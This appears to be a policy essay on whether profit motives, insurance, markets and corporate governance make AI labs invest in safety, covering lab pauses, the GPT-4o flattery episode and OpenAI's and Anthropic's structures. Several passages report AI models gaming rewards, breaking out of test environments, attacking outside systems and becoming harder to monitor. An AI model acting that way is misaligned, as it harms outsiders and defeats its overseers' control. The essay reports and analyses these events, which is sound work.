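Expected future profits can make owners careful, since they lose those too if the company fails. But this works only if an accident is the main threat to the company's survival. A company that is more likely to run out of money than to have a ruinous accident has a reason to spend less on safety. Trout cites studies linking low profit margins to worse safety, including one on airlines. They don't prove that a shortage of money caused the worse safety, but they are a reason to worry more about OpenAI, which has large losses, than about Alphabet.

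### When insurers would raise standards

Insurance can make a company take account of a loss too large for it to pay. Suppose the lab in the first example owns only $1 billion, and the law requires it to insure against the full $10 billion accident. At a 2% risk, the insurer expects to pay out $200 million a year and has to charge at least that. If the lab takes the $30 million step, the risk falls to 1% and the premium can fall to $100 million. After paying for the step, the lab saves $70 million a year, which equals society's net gain.

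The lab wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because it would pay $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. The arrangement also fails if the insurer can't tell whether the lab has taken the $2 million step. If the premium is $200 million either way, the lab has no financial reason to take the step, since the insurer will pay for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard, and it can make an insured company less careful than an uninsured one.

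Insurers raise safety standards only when they can check what a company does, and either charge safer companies less or refuse to cover unsafe ones. In other industries, they have often failed to raise standards. Some undercharged for risk to win customers from competitors, and some encouraged companies to meet requirements only on paper or hide information.

To avoid these problems, Trout proposes compulsory insurance that covers only AI catastrophes, ideally from a single mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to police one another. A mutual could also pay for safety research that no lab would fund alone because its competitors could use the results for free. A company wouldn't be allowed to meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer.

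The American nuclear industry built something similar after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Plant owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their mutual insurer covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to help set premiums. Trout credits this system with substantially raising safety standards, but notes that the federal regulator's power to revoke licences also mattered. Operators already had liability cover from another insurer before 1979, and it didn't prevent the accident. Trout also cites more direct evidence from oil drilling, where a study found that requiring insurance improved environmental outcomes.

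Commercial insurance can't cover the worst AI disasters, because insurers don't have enough money. Insurance against human extinction would be pointless, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Trout and colleagues expect businesses to be able to buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. For catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of control over AI, they suggest a mutual insurer for AI developers, special bonds and government guarantees.

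### How insurers, customers and investors have reacted

So far, many insurers have responded to AI by covering less of it. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance wording, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. By July, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes was seeing more and more insurers apply to state regulators to use the clauses, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers evidence about AI risks, thinks exclusions are spreading faster than new cover (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, 2026).

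Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had attacked outside companies during tests. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most cyber insurers responded by clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI, though some discussed exclusions for failures that could hit many customers at once. The insurers have few past claims to use in setting prices.

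Neither response rewards a careful lab much. A business that loses its cover may choose its AI supplier more carefully, but an exclusion for all generative AI applies equally to the safest model and the most dangerous one. Trout and colleagues say that most of the AI risk that insurers still carry is in policies that don't mention AI, so premiums don't reflect it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only a fifth of businesses said they had a mature system for governing AI agents.

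Revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI grew by nearly half in the quarter when they disclosed the break-ins, so customers didn't desert the labs. This is a weak test of how customers would react to a serious accident, because the break-ins caused no reported damage and sales might have grown even faster without them. The break-ins may have lowered the price of Anthropic's shares in November, but investors clearly still bought them.

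Researchers have measured how share prices respond to news about what AI can do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies' returns around the release of major models. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) finds that one piece of news about AI agents mainly hurt the shares of companies whose business the agents threatened. Neither paper shows whether investors punish a lab for an accident.

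Older industries give a better idea of what a serious accident might do. Three Mile Island caused a public and regulatory backlash against every American nuclear company, including those that had done nothing wrong. If customers blame one lab for an accident, they may move to its competitors, which gives each lab a strong reason to be careful. If they blame AI in general, careful labs lose business too, and each lab bears only part of the damage its carelessness does to the industry.

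### Frequent harms and rare ones

Trout sorts accidents by how large and frequent they are and by whether they hurt customers or outsiders. Applied to AI, the incentives look like this:

| | Customers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | Bad advice from a chatbot: strong incentive, because customers notice and leave | Copying an artist's work: depends on whether victims can identify the company and afford to sue |
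| Rare and very large | A coding agent's bug shuts down many companies: moderate incentive, because buyers care but can't easily judge the risk | A model escapes during testing and commits major crimes: weak incentive, because outsiders have only the courts and the company may be unable to pay |

The market thus deals fairly well with everyday failures that customers can see, but badly with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. It can also deal badly with small harms if customers like the product that causes them. For example, a swindler who wants help writing fraudulent emails will prefer a chatbot that doesn't refuse.

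When accidents are rare, even buyers who care about safety can learn little from a lab's clean record. A lab that runs a 2% risk of an accident each year has about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one. A lab that pays for the $30 million step every year has about a 95% chance. After five years, most labs of either kind will have a clean record, but each careful lab will have spent $150 million more.

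## What companies did when safety cost them money

If labs spend on safety only while it pays, we would expect them to keep cheap precautions and drop those that threaten revenue. Lovely predicts much the same about alignment. Labs have already made quite a few decisions in which caution conflicted with revenue, and these provide a rough test.

### How much one decision can reveal

Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be safety-minded or purely profit-seeking. A safety-minded lab would accept large losses to avoid a disaster. After an accident, the lab stops training for two weeks. A safety-minded lab would do this 90% of the time, and a profit-seeking one 60% of the time, because a short pause costs little and looks good. The observer should now be 60% confident that the lab is safety-minded, up from 50%.

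If a pause cost half a year's revenue, a safety-minded lab might accept it 50% of the time and a profit-seeking one 5% of the time. An observer who initially thought a lab equally likely to be either type should then be 91% confident that it is safety-minded after seeing it pause. Cheap precautions therefore reveal little about a company, even if the people who ordered them were sincere. Skipping a cheap test reflects worse on a company than giving up a safeguard that would have bankrupted it.

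Outsiders also see an unrepresentative sample of decisions, because companies tend to announce the ones that flatter them and employees tend to leak the ones that don't. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to learn tricks for earning rewards without doing the task properly. The company described this at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after break-ins by its models had given it a reason to list its precautions. A decision not to run a test usually leaves nothing to announce or leak, so the known cases can't show how often companies choose safety over money.

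### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

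The policy had some effect. To comply with it, Anthropic built programs called classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It began applying this level of protection in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the policy's first version.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with one that dropped the general promise to pause. The new version separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious set of safeguards, which it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Many of its plans are now nonbinding public goals on which it grades itself. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

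The company gave several reasons. Its models now passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But slower laboratory trials hadn't clearly shown that the risk was high. Governments had done less than it had hoped. A single company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

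Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) emphasizes competition most. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Critics can fairly say that this is what one would expect from a company seeking profit. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had found affordable and withdrew a promise that could one day have stopped it from selling its best models. By its own account, it had not yet had to choose between that promise and sales, so the revision saved it no money at the time. But it gained the freedom to keep selling later, which is worth a lot to a company with such large compute bills.

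A charity with the same beliefs might have made the same decision, though, because stopping alone does little good if another lab will create the same danger anyway. The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which is hard to check and suits its shareholders. But around the same time, Anthropic risked government contracts by refusing to lift its limits on military use, which a company that always put revenue first would probably not have done.

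The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions mentioned doing so if other developers made no similar commitments. A promise that a company can withdraw on its own offers less protection the more expensive it is to keep.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

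Anthropic still commits to delaying its models in some situations, but these depend on its competitors. They concern what it calls "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
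| All competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their safety |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a company to delay in a close race with a careless rival, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even then. Developers have the most reason to skimp on safety when a race is close. The promises suit a stag hunt, in which each side cooperates if it is sure the other will. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a lead and whether the evidence about its rivals is good enough.

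OpenAI added a similar clause to its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, though it promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. Clauses like these could let one careless lab lower standards at several others. They cost nothing until a rival neglects safety, so they are weak evidence of how either company would behave if its sales were at stake.

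### Shorter tests and a flattering chatbot

OpenAI held back GPT-4 for seven months of alignment testing before releasing it in March 2023, according to *OpenAI paces the frontier*. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months.

Competition is the obvious explanation for the shorter tests, because OpenAI had few serious rivals in 2022 and several by 2025. Shorter testing lets a company earn revenue sooner and gives competitors less time to release something better. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations may be true, but automated tests mostly find dangers their designers thought of. One tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

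On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version flattered users excessively, praising bad ideas and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The usual tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial seemed to like it. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

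OpenAI could have produced a flattering model without anyone intending it, because people gave pleasing answers higher ratings, OpenAI trained the model on those ratings, and it relied on users' approval again when deciding to launch. The quick reversal fits the idea that markets deal well with failures customers can see, since many users noticed the flattery and made fun of it. OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

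Customers are less likely to push a company to fix a product they have become attached to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It may have wanted to keep their subscriptions or to respect their wishes.

Social media companies have faced the conflict between safety and profit for longer than AI companies. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively. The settlement doesn't require Meta to admit wrongdoing. If the claims were true, Meta had years to earn money from the design before the settlement.

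### Two labs stop some of their training

The clearest examples of labs accepting a cost came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

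OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in and to evidence that Astra, its next model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, so monitoring $100 million of computing would cost another $20 million. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in the autumn. If Astra raised them by 10%, releasing it two weeks late would, as a rough guess, cost about $190 million. That is a lot of money, but it is 0.4% of a year's revenue, and OpenAI could easily survive it.

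OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI gave it first to a limited set of organisations, planned to extend it to most paying customers within days, and restricted its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI released the model even though it acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, a decline it called serious.

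Later that month, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. An internal research model had found a gap in the security of its training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier models in training. The pause lasted at most eleven days.

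Concern about safety plausibly explains both pauses, but OpenAI also had other reasons to slow down. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, said he thought the company was making a legitimate effort but would have lost even more researchers without a pause. The article lists several recent departures from OpenAI's safety teams. More than 1,100 employees of leading labs had also just asked the US government for a way to slow AI development if necessary.

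OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, points out that they needed better models to justify their enormous valuations. But another break-in just before a share sale could have been very expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the two companies competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing down so much that customers leave.

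In *Will Anthropic slow down* (2026), the journalist Alex Heath argued that the market would probably have reacted strongly if a listed company had paused as OpenAI did. Anthropic has been listed since November, so if it pauses again, its share price will give some idea of what investors expect the pause to cost.

In mid-August, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. The statements are compatible, since most of the training may have continued, but the timing shows how little outsiders can learn from a lab's public position at the time.

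Anthropic had made larger changes in the spring, before its own break-ins. In April it froze its production training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, such as tasks a model could pass by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

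Anthropic later tested whether flawed tasks matter by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The company's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree, which suggests that cleaning up the training environments made them safer.

The effort was probably good for business too. A model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product, and the security work helped protect Anthropic's most valuable property from theft. The effort also did no obvious financial damage, since Anthropic made an operating profit in the quarter that began in April.

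In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension probably cost Anthropic little revenue, because Claude could still use the web for customers. But it makes testing harder, since Anthropic must now judge how an agent will behave online without letting it go online. Fear of angering the government might explain the decision just as well as concern for the websites.

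All these pauses were temporary, and the companies set the terms themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* argues that calls for coordinated rules let labs pose as champions of safety while they continue to compete. But a lab that feared losing customers to less careful rivals would also ask for rules that bind everyone.

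### Holding back a model or one of its skills

Labs have delayed or limited releases since before they had much to sell. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up very little revenue.

Delays have become more expensive since then. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model planned for release the following week, and Sam Altman said it needed more time for safety tests, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI pulls brakes on open-weight AI model*. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Once a company publishes them, anyone can run and alter the model, and the company can't take it back. OpenAI released the model in August. Because the company earned most of its money from its private models, delaying a free one by a few weeks still cost it fairly little.

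Free models matter more to Chinese labs that compete by publishing their weights. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In independent tests, the model had tied for best open-weight model with Kimi K3, from the rival Chinese lab Moonshot, so the delay gave Moonshot more time to pull ahead.

Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, by removing cybersecurity-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks. This cut the model's score on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81%, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), and so doubled its failure rate. The model's predecessor had scored only 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking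 skills* (2026), so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond what was already possible. For an open-weight model, removing skills during training makes more sense than teaching the model to refuse, because users can remove the refusals. Moonshot also had reason to worry about its reputation. When British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

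Pressure from Beijing is another possible explanation, but the timing makes it unlikely unless Moonshot knew about the government's plans in advance. Only a week before the announcement, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware, and Moonshot had to filter its data before or during training.

Moonshot says the model kept its general programming skills, which are what most customers pay for. The filtering may have lost it some sales to security companies, which look for flaws to fix, but probably few others. Keeping the weights private would have been a more expensive precaution, but Moonshot planned to publish them by 4 November.

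## Who controls an AI company when mission and profit conflict

A lab can pause training or hold back a model only if the people who want to do so have the power to decide. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and everybody expects the company to make money. The best-known AI labs promised to be different. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, Lévesque (2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three claim to work for the benefit of humanity, but their legal structures differ a great deal. If structure mattered much, they should behave differently when their mission conflicts with profit. Lévesque thinks all three instead end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

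OpenAI is the best test case because it has had three structures in ten years, and its founders' emails, a private diary and sworn testimony about the changes are now public.

### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it couldn't sell shares. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it $38 million in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

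By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take far more compute than donors were likely to pay for. Emails OpenAI published in 2024 show that they largely agreed on setting up a for-profit company, then disagreed over who would run it. Musk wanted most of the shares, control of the board at first, and the job of chief executive, which Sam Altman wanted too. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, objected that Musk's terms could give him absolute control over AGI. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. He later suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and he left the board in February 2018.

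That December, Musk warned his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

The email supports OpenAI's account that the cost of compute forced it to change, especially since Musk later sued over the change. But it doesn't show what kind of company OpenAI had to become. A company can sell shares with unlimited or limited returns, and OpenAI first tried limited returns.

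### How the cap on returns worked

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm controlled by its nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower caps for later investors. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described the size of the cap as "not transparent".

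With a 100-fold cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit got anything above that. If the stake would otherwise have paid the investor $3 billion, for example, the nonprofit got $2 billion of it.

A cap can also make investors more careful. Suppose an investor's stake will be worth $800 million if OpenAI spends another year on testing. If OpenAI hurries instead, the stake has a 20% chance of being worth $5 billion and an 80% chance of being worth nothing. Without a cap, hurrying is worth $1 billion on average, so an investor interested only in money would prefer it. If the investor's returns are capped at $1 billion, hurrying is worth only $200 million on average, and testing is the better choice.

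But suppose the stake would be worth $100 million after careful testing, while hurrying gives a 20% chance of $1 billion. Hurrying is worth $200 million on average, with or without the cap. A cap set at 100 times the original investment therefore doesn't restrain investors until the company is extremely valuable.

OpenAI also promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI's own leaders would have to judge when a project was close enough.

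### Five days in November 2023

Under this structure, the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. He was chief executive again by 22 November, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company running without its staff. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk, which gave them a financial reason to want Altman back. But the employees may also have trusted him, and the directors explained their decision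 so poorly that even people with no shares might have sided with him.

Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* argues that OpenAI had been a "Microsoft satellite" since 2019, when Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in return for privileged access to OpenAI's models and some influence over its work. This overstates Microsoft's control, since it had no seat on the board and learned of Sam Altman's dismissal only just before the public did. Its influence came from having enough money and compute to offer jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

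*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that groups surrounding a private AI company may threaten its mission more than its shareholders do. The labs designed their structures to protect the mission from shareholders, who can sue or vote directors out, but no shareholder won a lawsuit or a vote in November 2023. When mission and returns conflict, those who prevail can include employees who own shares and a supplier with jobs to offer, as well as the investors whom critics expect to win.

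### Lifting the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and free it from the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would receive shares in exchange and spend its wealth on separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said the change was necessary to attract more investment. The Elysian, a newsletter, reports that critics feared the company would then answer to investors such as SoftBank, the Japanese group leading a $40 billion funding round. SoftBank had reserved the right to cut its contribution sharply if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

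Opponents of OpenAI's restructuring plan appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The open letter *Not for Private Gain*, whose signatories included three Nobel laureates, urged them to block the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

Under the final deal, reached in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. It also received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft got about 27%. The two attorneys general obtained a promise that the directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. But the deal removed the cap on investors' returns, and the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves, because almost the same people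 initially sat on both boards.

Whether the nonprofit gained financially depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take at most $400 billion between them. (The real total is unknown.) The nonprofit's share would then have been:

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
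| $540 billion | $140 billion | $140 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $520 billion |

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation does better under the new deal if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but much worse if OpenAI builds AGI and earns a large part of the world's income. The founders had designed the profit cap for the second case. The foundation can get more shares if the share price is more than ten times as high after 15 years, but this would still give it far less than all profit above a cap.

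### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a charity and of enriching themselves, and told the jurors that it was "not OK to steal a charity". Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that he wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust. He also wanted Altman off the board.

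OpenAI denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever. It argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit company, objected mainly because he couldn't control it, and wanted to damage a competitor of xAI, the company he founded in 2023.

The evidence embarrassed both OpenAI and Musk. In his 2017 diary, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary out of context. Brockman testified that his stake is now worth about $30 billion. Emails from the same year as the diary support OpenAI's claim that Musk wanted to run a for-profit OpenAI himself. Altman testified that the founders created OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person".

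On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft for aiding the alleged breach. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The verdict implies that Musk knew, or should have known, about the basis for his claims by about 2021. This isn't surprising, since the for-profit arm and Microsoft's first investment both dated from 2019. But the jury never decided whether OpenAI's founders had made a binding promise to keep it a charity, or whether they had broken one. Soon after Musk sued, Tallarita (2024) argued in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* that the case showed how hard it is for founders to commit a company to a social purpose in a way that anybody can enforce. The outcome strengthens that argument,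 because even a three-week trial involving some of the richest litigants in the world didn't settle whether the founders were bound.

The verdict also removed an obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying the company first had "a lot of stuff to do", including work on safety and alignment, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. That may be true, but a company with large losses also has commercial reasons to wait. Brockman now expects OpenAI to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

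### Who can take a lab to court over its mission?

The three labs have different answers to who chooses the directors and who can sue if the directors neglect the mission:

| | Who chooses the directors | Who can sue over the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with just over half the votes held by Google's two founders | Nobody, because Alphabet has no special legal duty to pursue DeepMind's mission |
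| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The two attorneys general, and shareholders with at least 2% of the shares |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of the seven, and the founders can decide the other three | Shareholders with at least $2 million of shares |

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must consider profit, the public purpose, and the interests of people the company affects, but the law doesn't set how much weight each should get. A court will generally accept a decision if the directors had adequate information and no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

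Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. Someone who loses a job to an AI model, or is hurt in an accident, can't use the public purpose in the company's charter to challenge its decisions. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would cost $25 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Anthropic's listing made its mission easier to enforce, since anyone can now qualify by buying about 24,000 shares. But a shareholder who wins such a case might lose money, because a company that gives its mission more weight may earn less.

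Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls the use of public benefit corporations in AI a successful form of "ethics-washing" that lets companies look responsible without changing what they do. A company can also give up the status, as Musk's xAI did in 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

DeepMind has even less legal protection. Google bought it in 2014, and its founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, but the talks failed in 2021. Alphabet's directors may let DeepMind put safety ahead of profit, but nobody can sue them for choosing profit.

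Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control it through shares with ten votes each. For example, if founders own 10 of a company's 100 shares, and their shares carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, they have 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, but receive only a tenth of the profits. Page and Brin could therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety without losing control. Alphabet can also fund DeepMind without new investors. But whether Alphabet gives up profit for safety depends entirely on what Page and Brin want.

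### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may legally give weight to its mission, but shareholders usually elect them, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. A director who sacrifices too much profit can lose the next election. To address this, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a special share that lets them elect a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

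Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the founders' special share lets them choose who fills the three seats that the trust doesn't fill. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that neither the founders' share nor the trust's carries any right to profit. Ordinary shareholders get the profits but, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

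The trust has less influence than its four board seats suggest. According to Popular AI, the prospectus gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they act mainly by choosing directors. They haven't always used even that power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reports that one of the trust's seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. That left the board evenly split between directors chosen by the trust and those chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken a tie.

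Shortly before the listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust can block important company decisions, but that Anthropic had not disclosed the rules in the agreement that governs it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both groups own shares, so if a cautious decision would halve the share price, people with a great deal of money at stake could overrule the only people with none.

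Mowshowitz also describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified to notice a conflict of interest but would probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

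The founders' share lasts until the group that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes follow those of the public shareholders. After the founders' share ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need more than one election to replace those the trust doesn't choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that most large American companies have dropped staggered terms and now elect every director each year.

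Extra votes for founders are common in technology companies, so they are not a sign of an unusual mission. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares. Investors have had little financial reason to refuse this arrangement. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused this, because the founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes.

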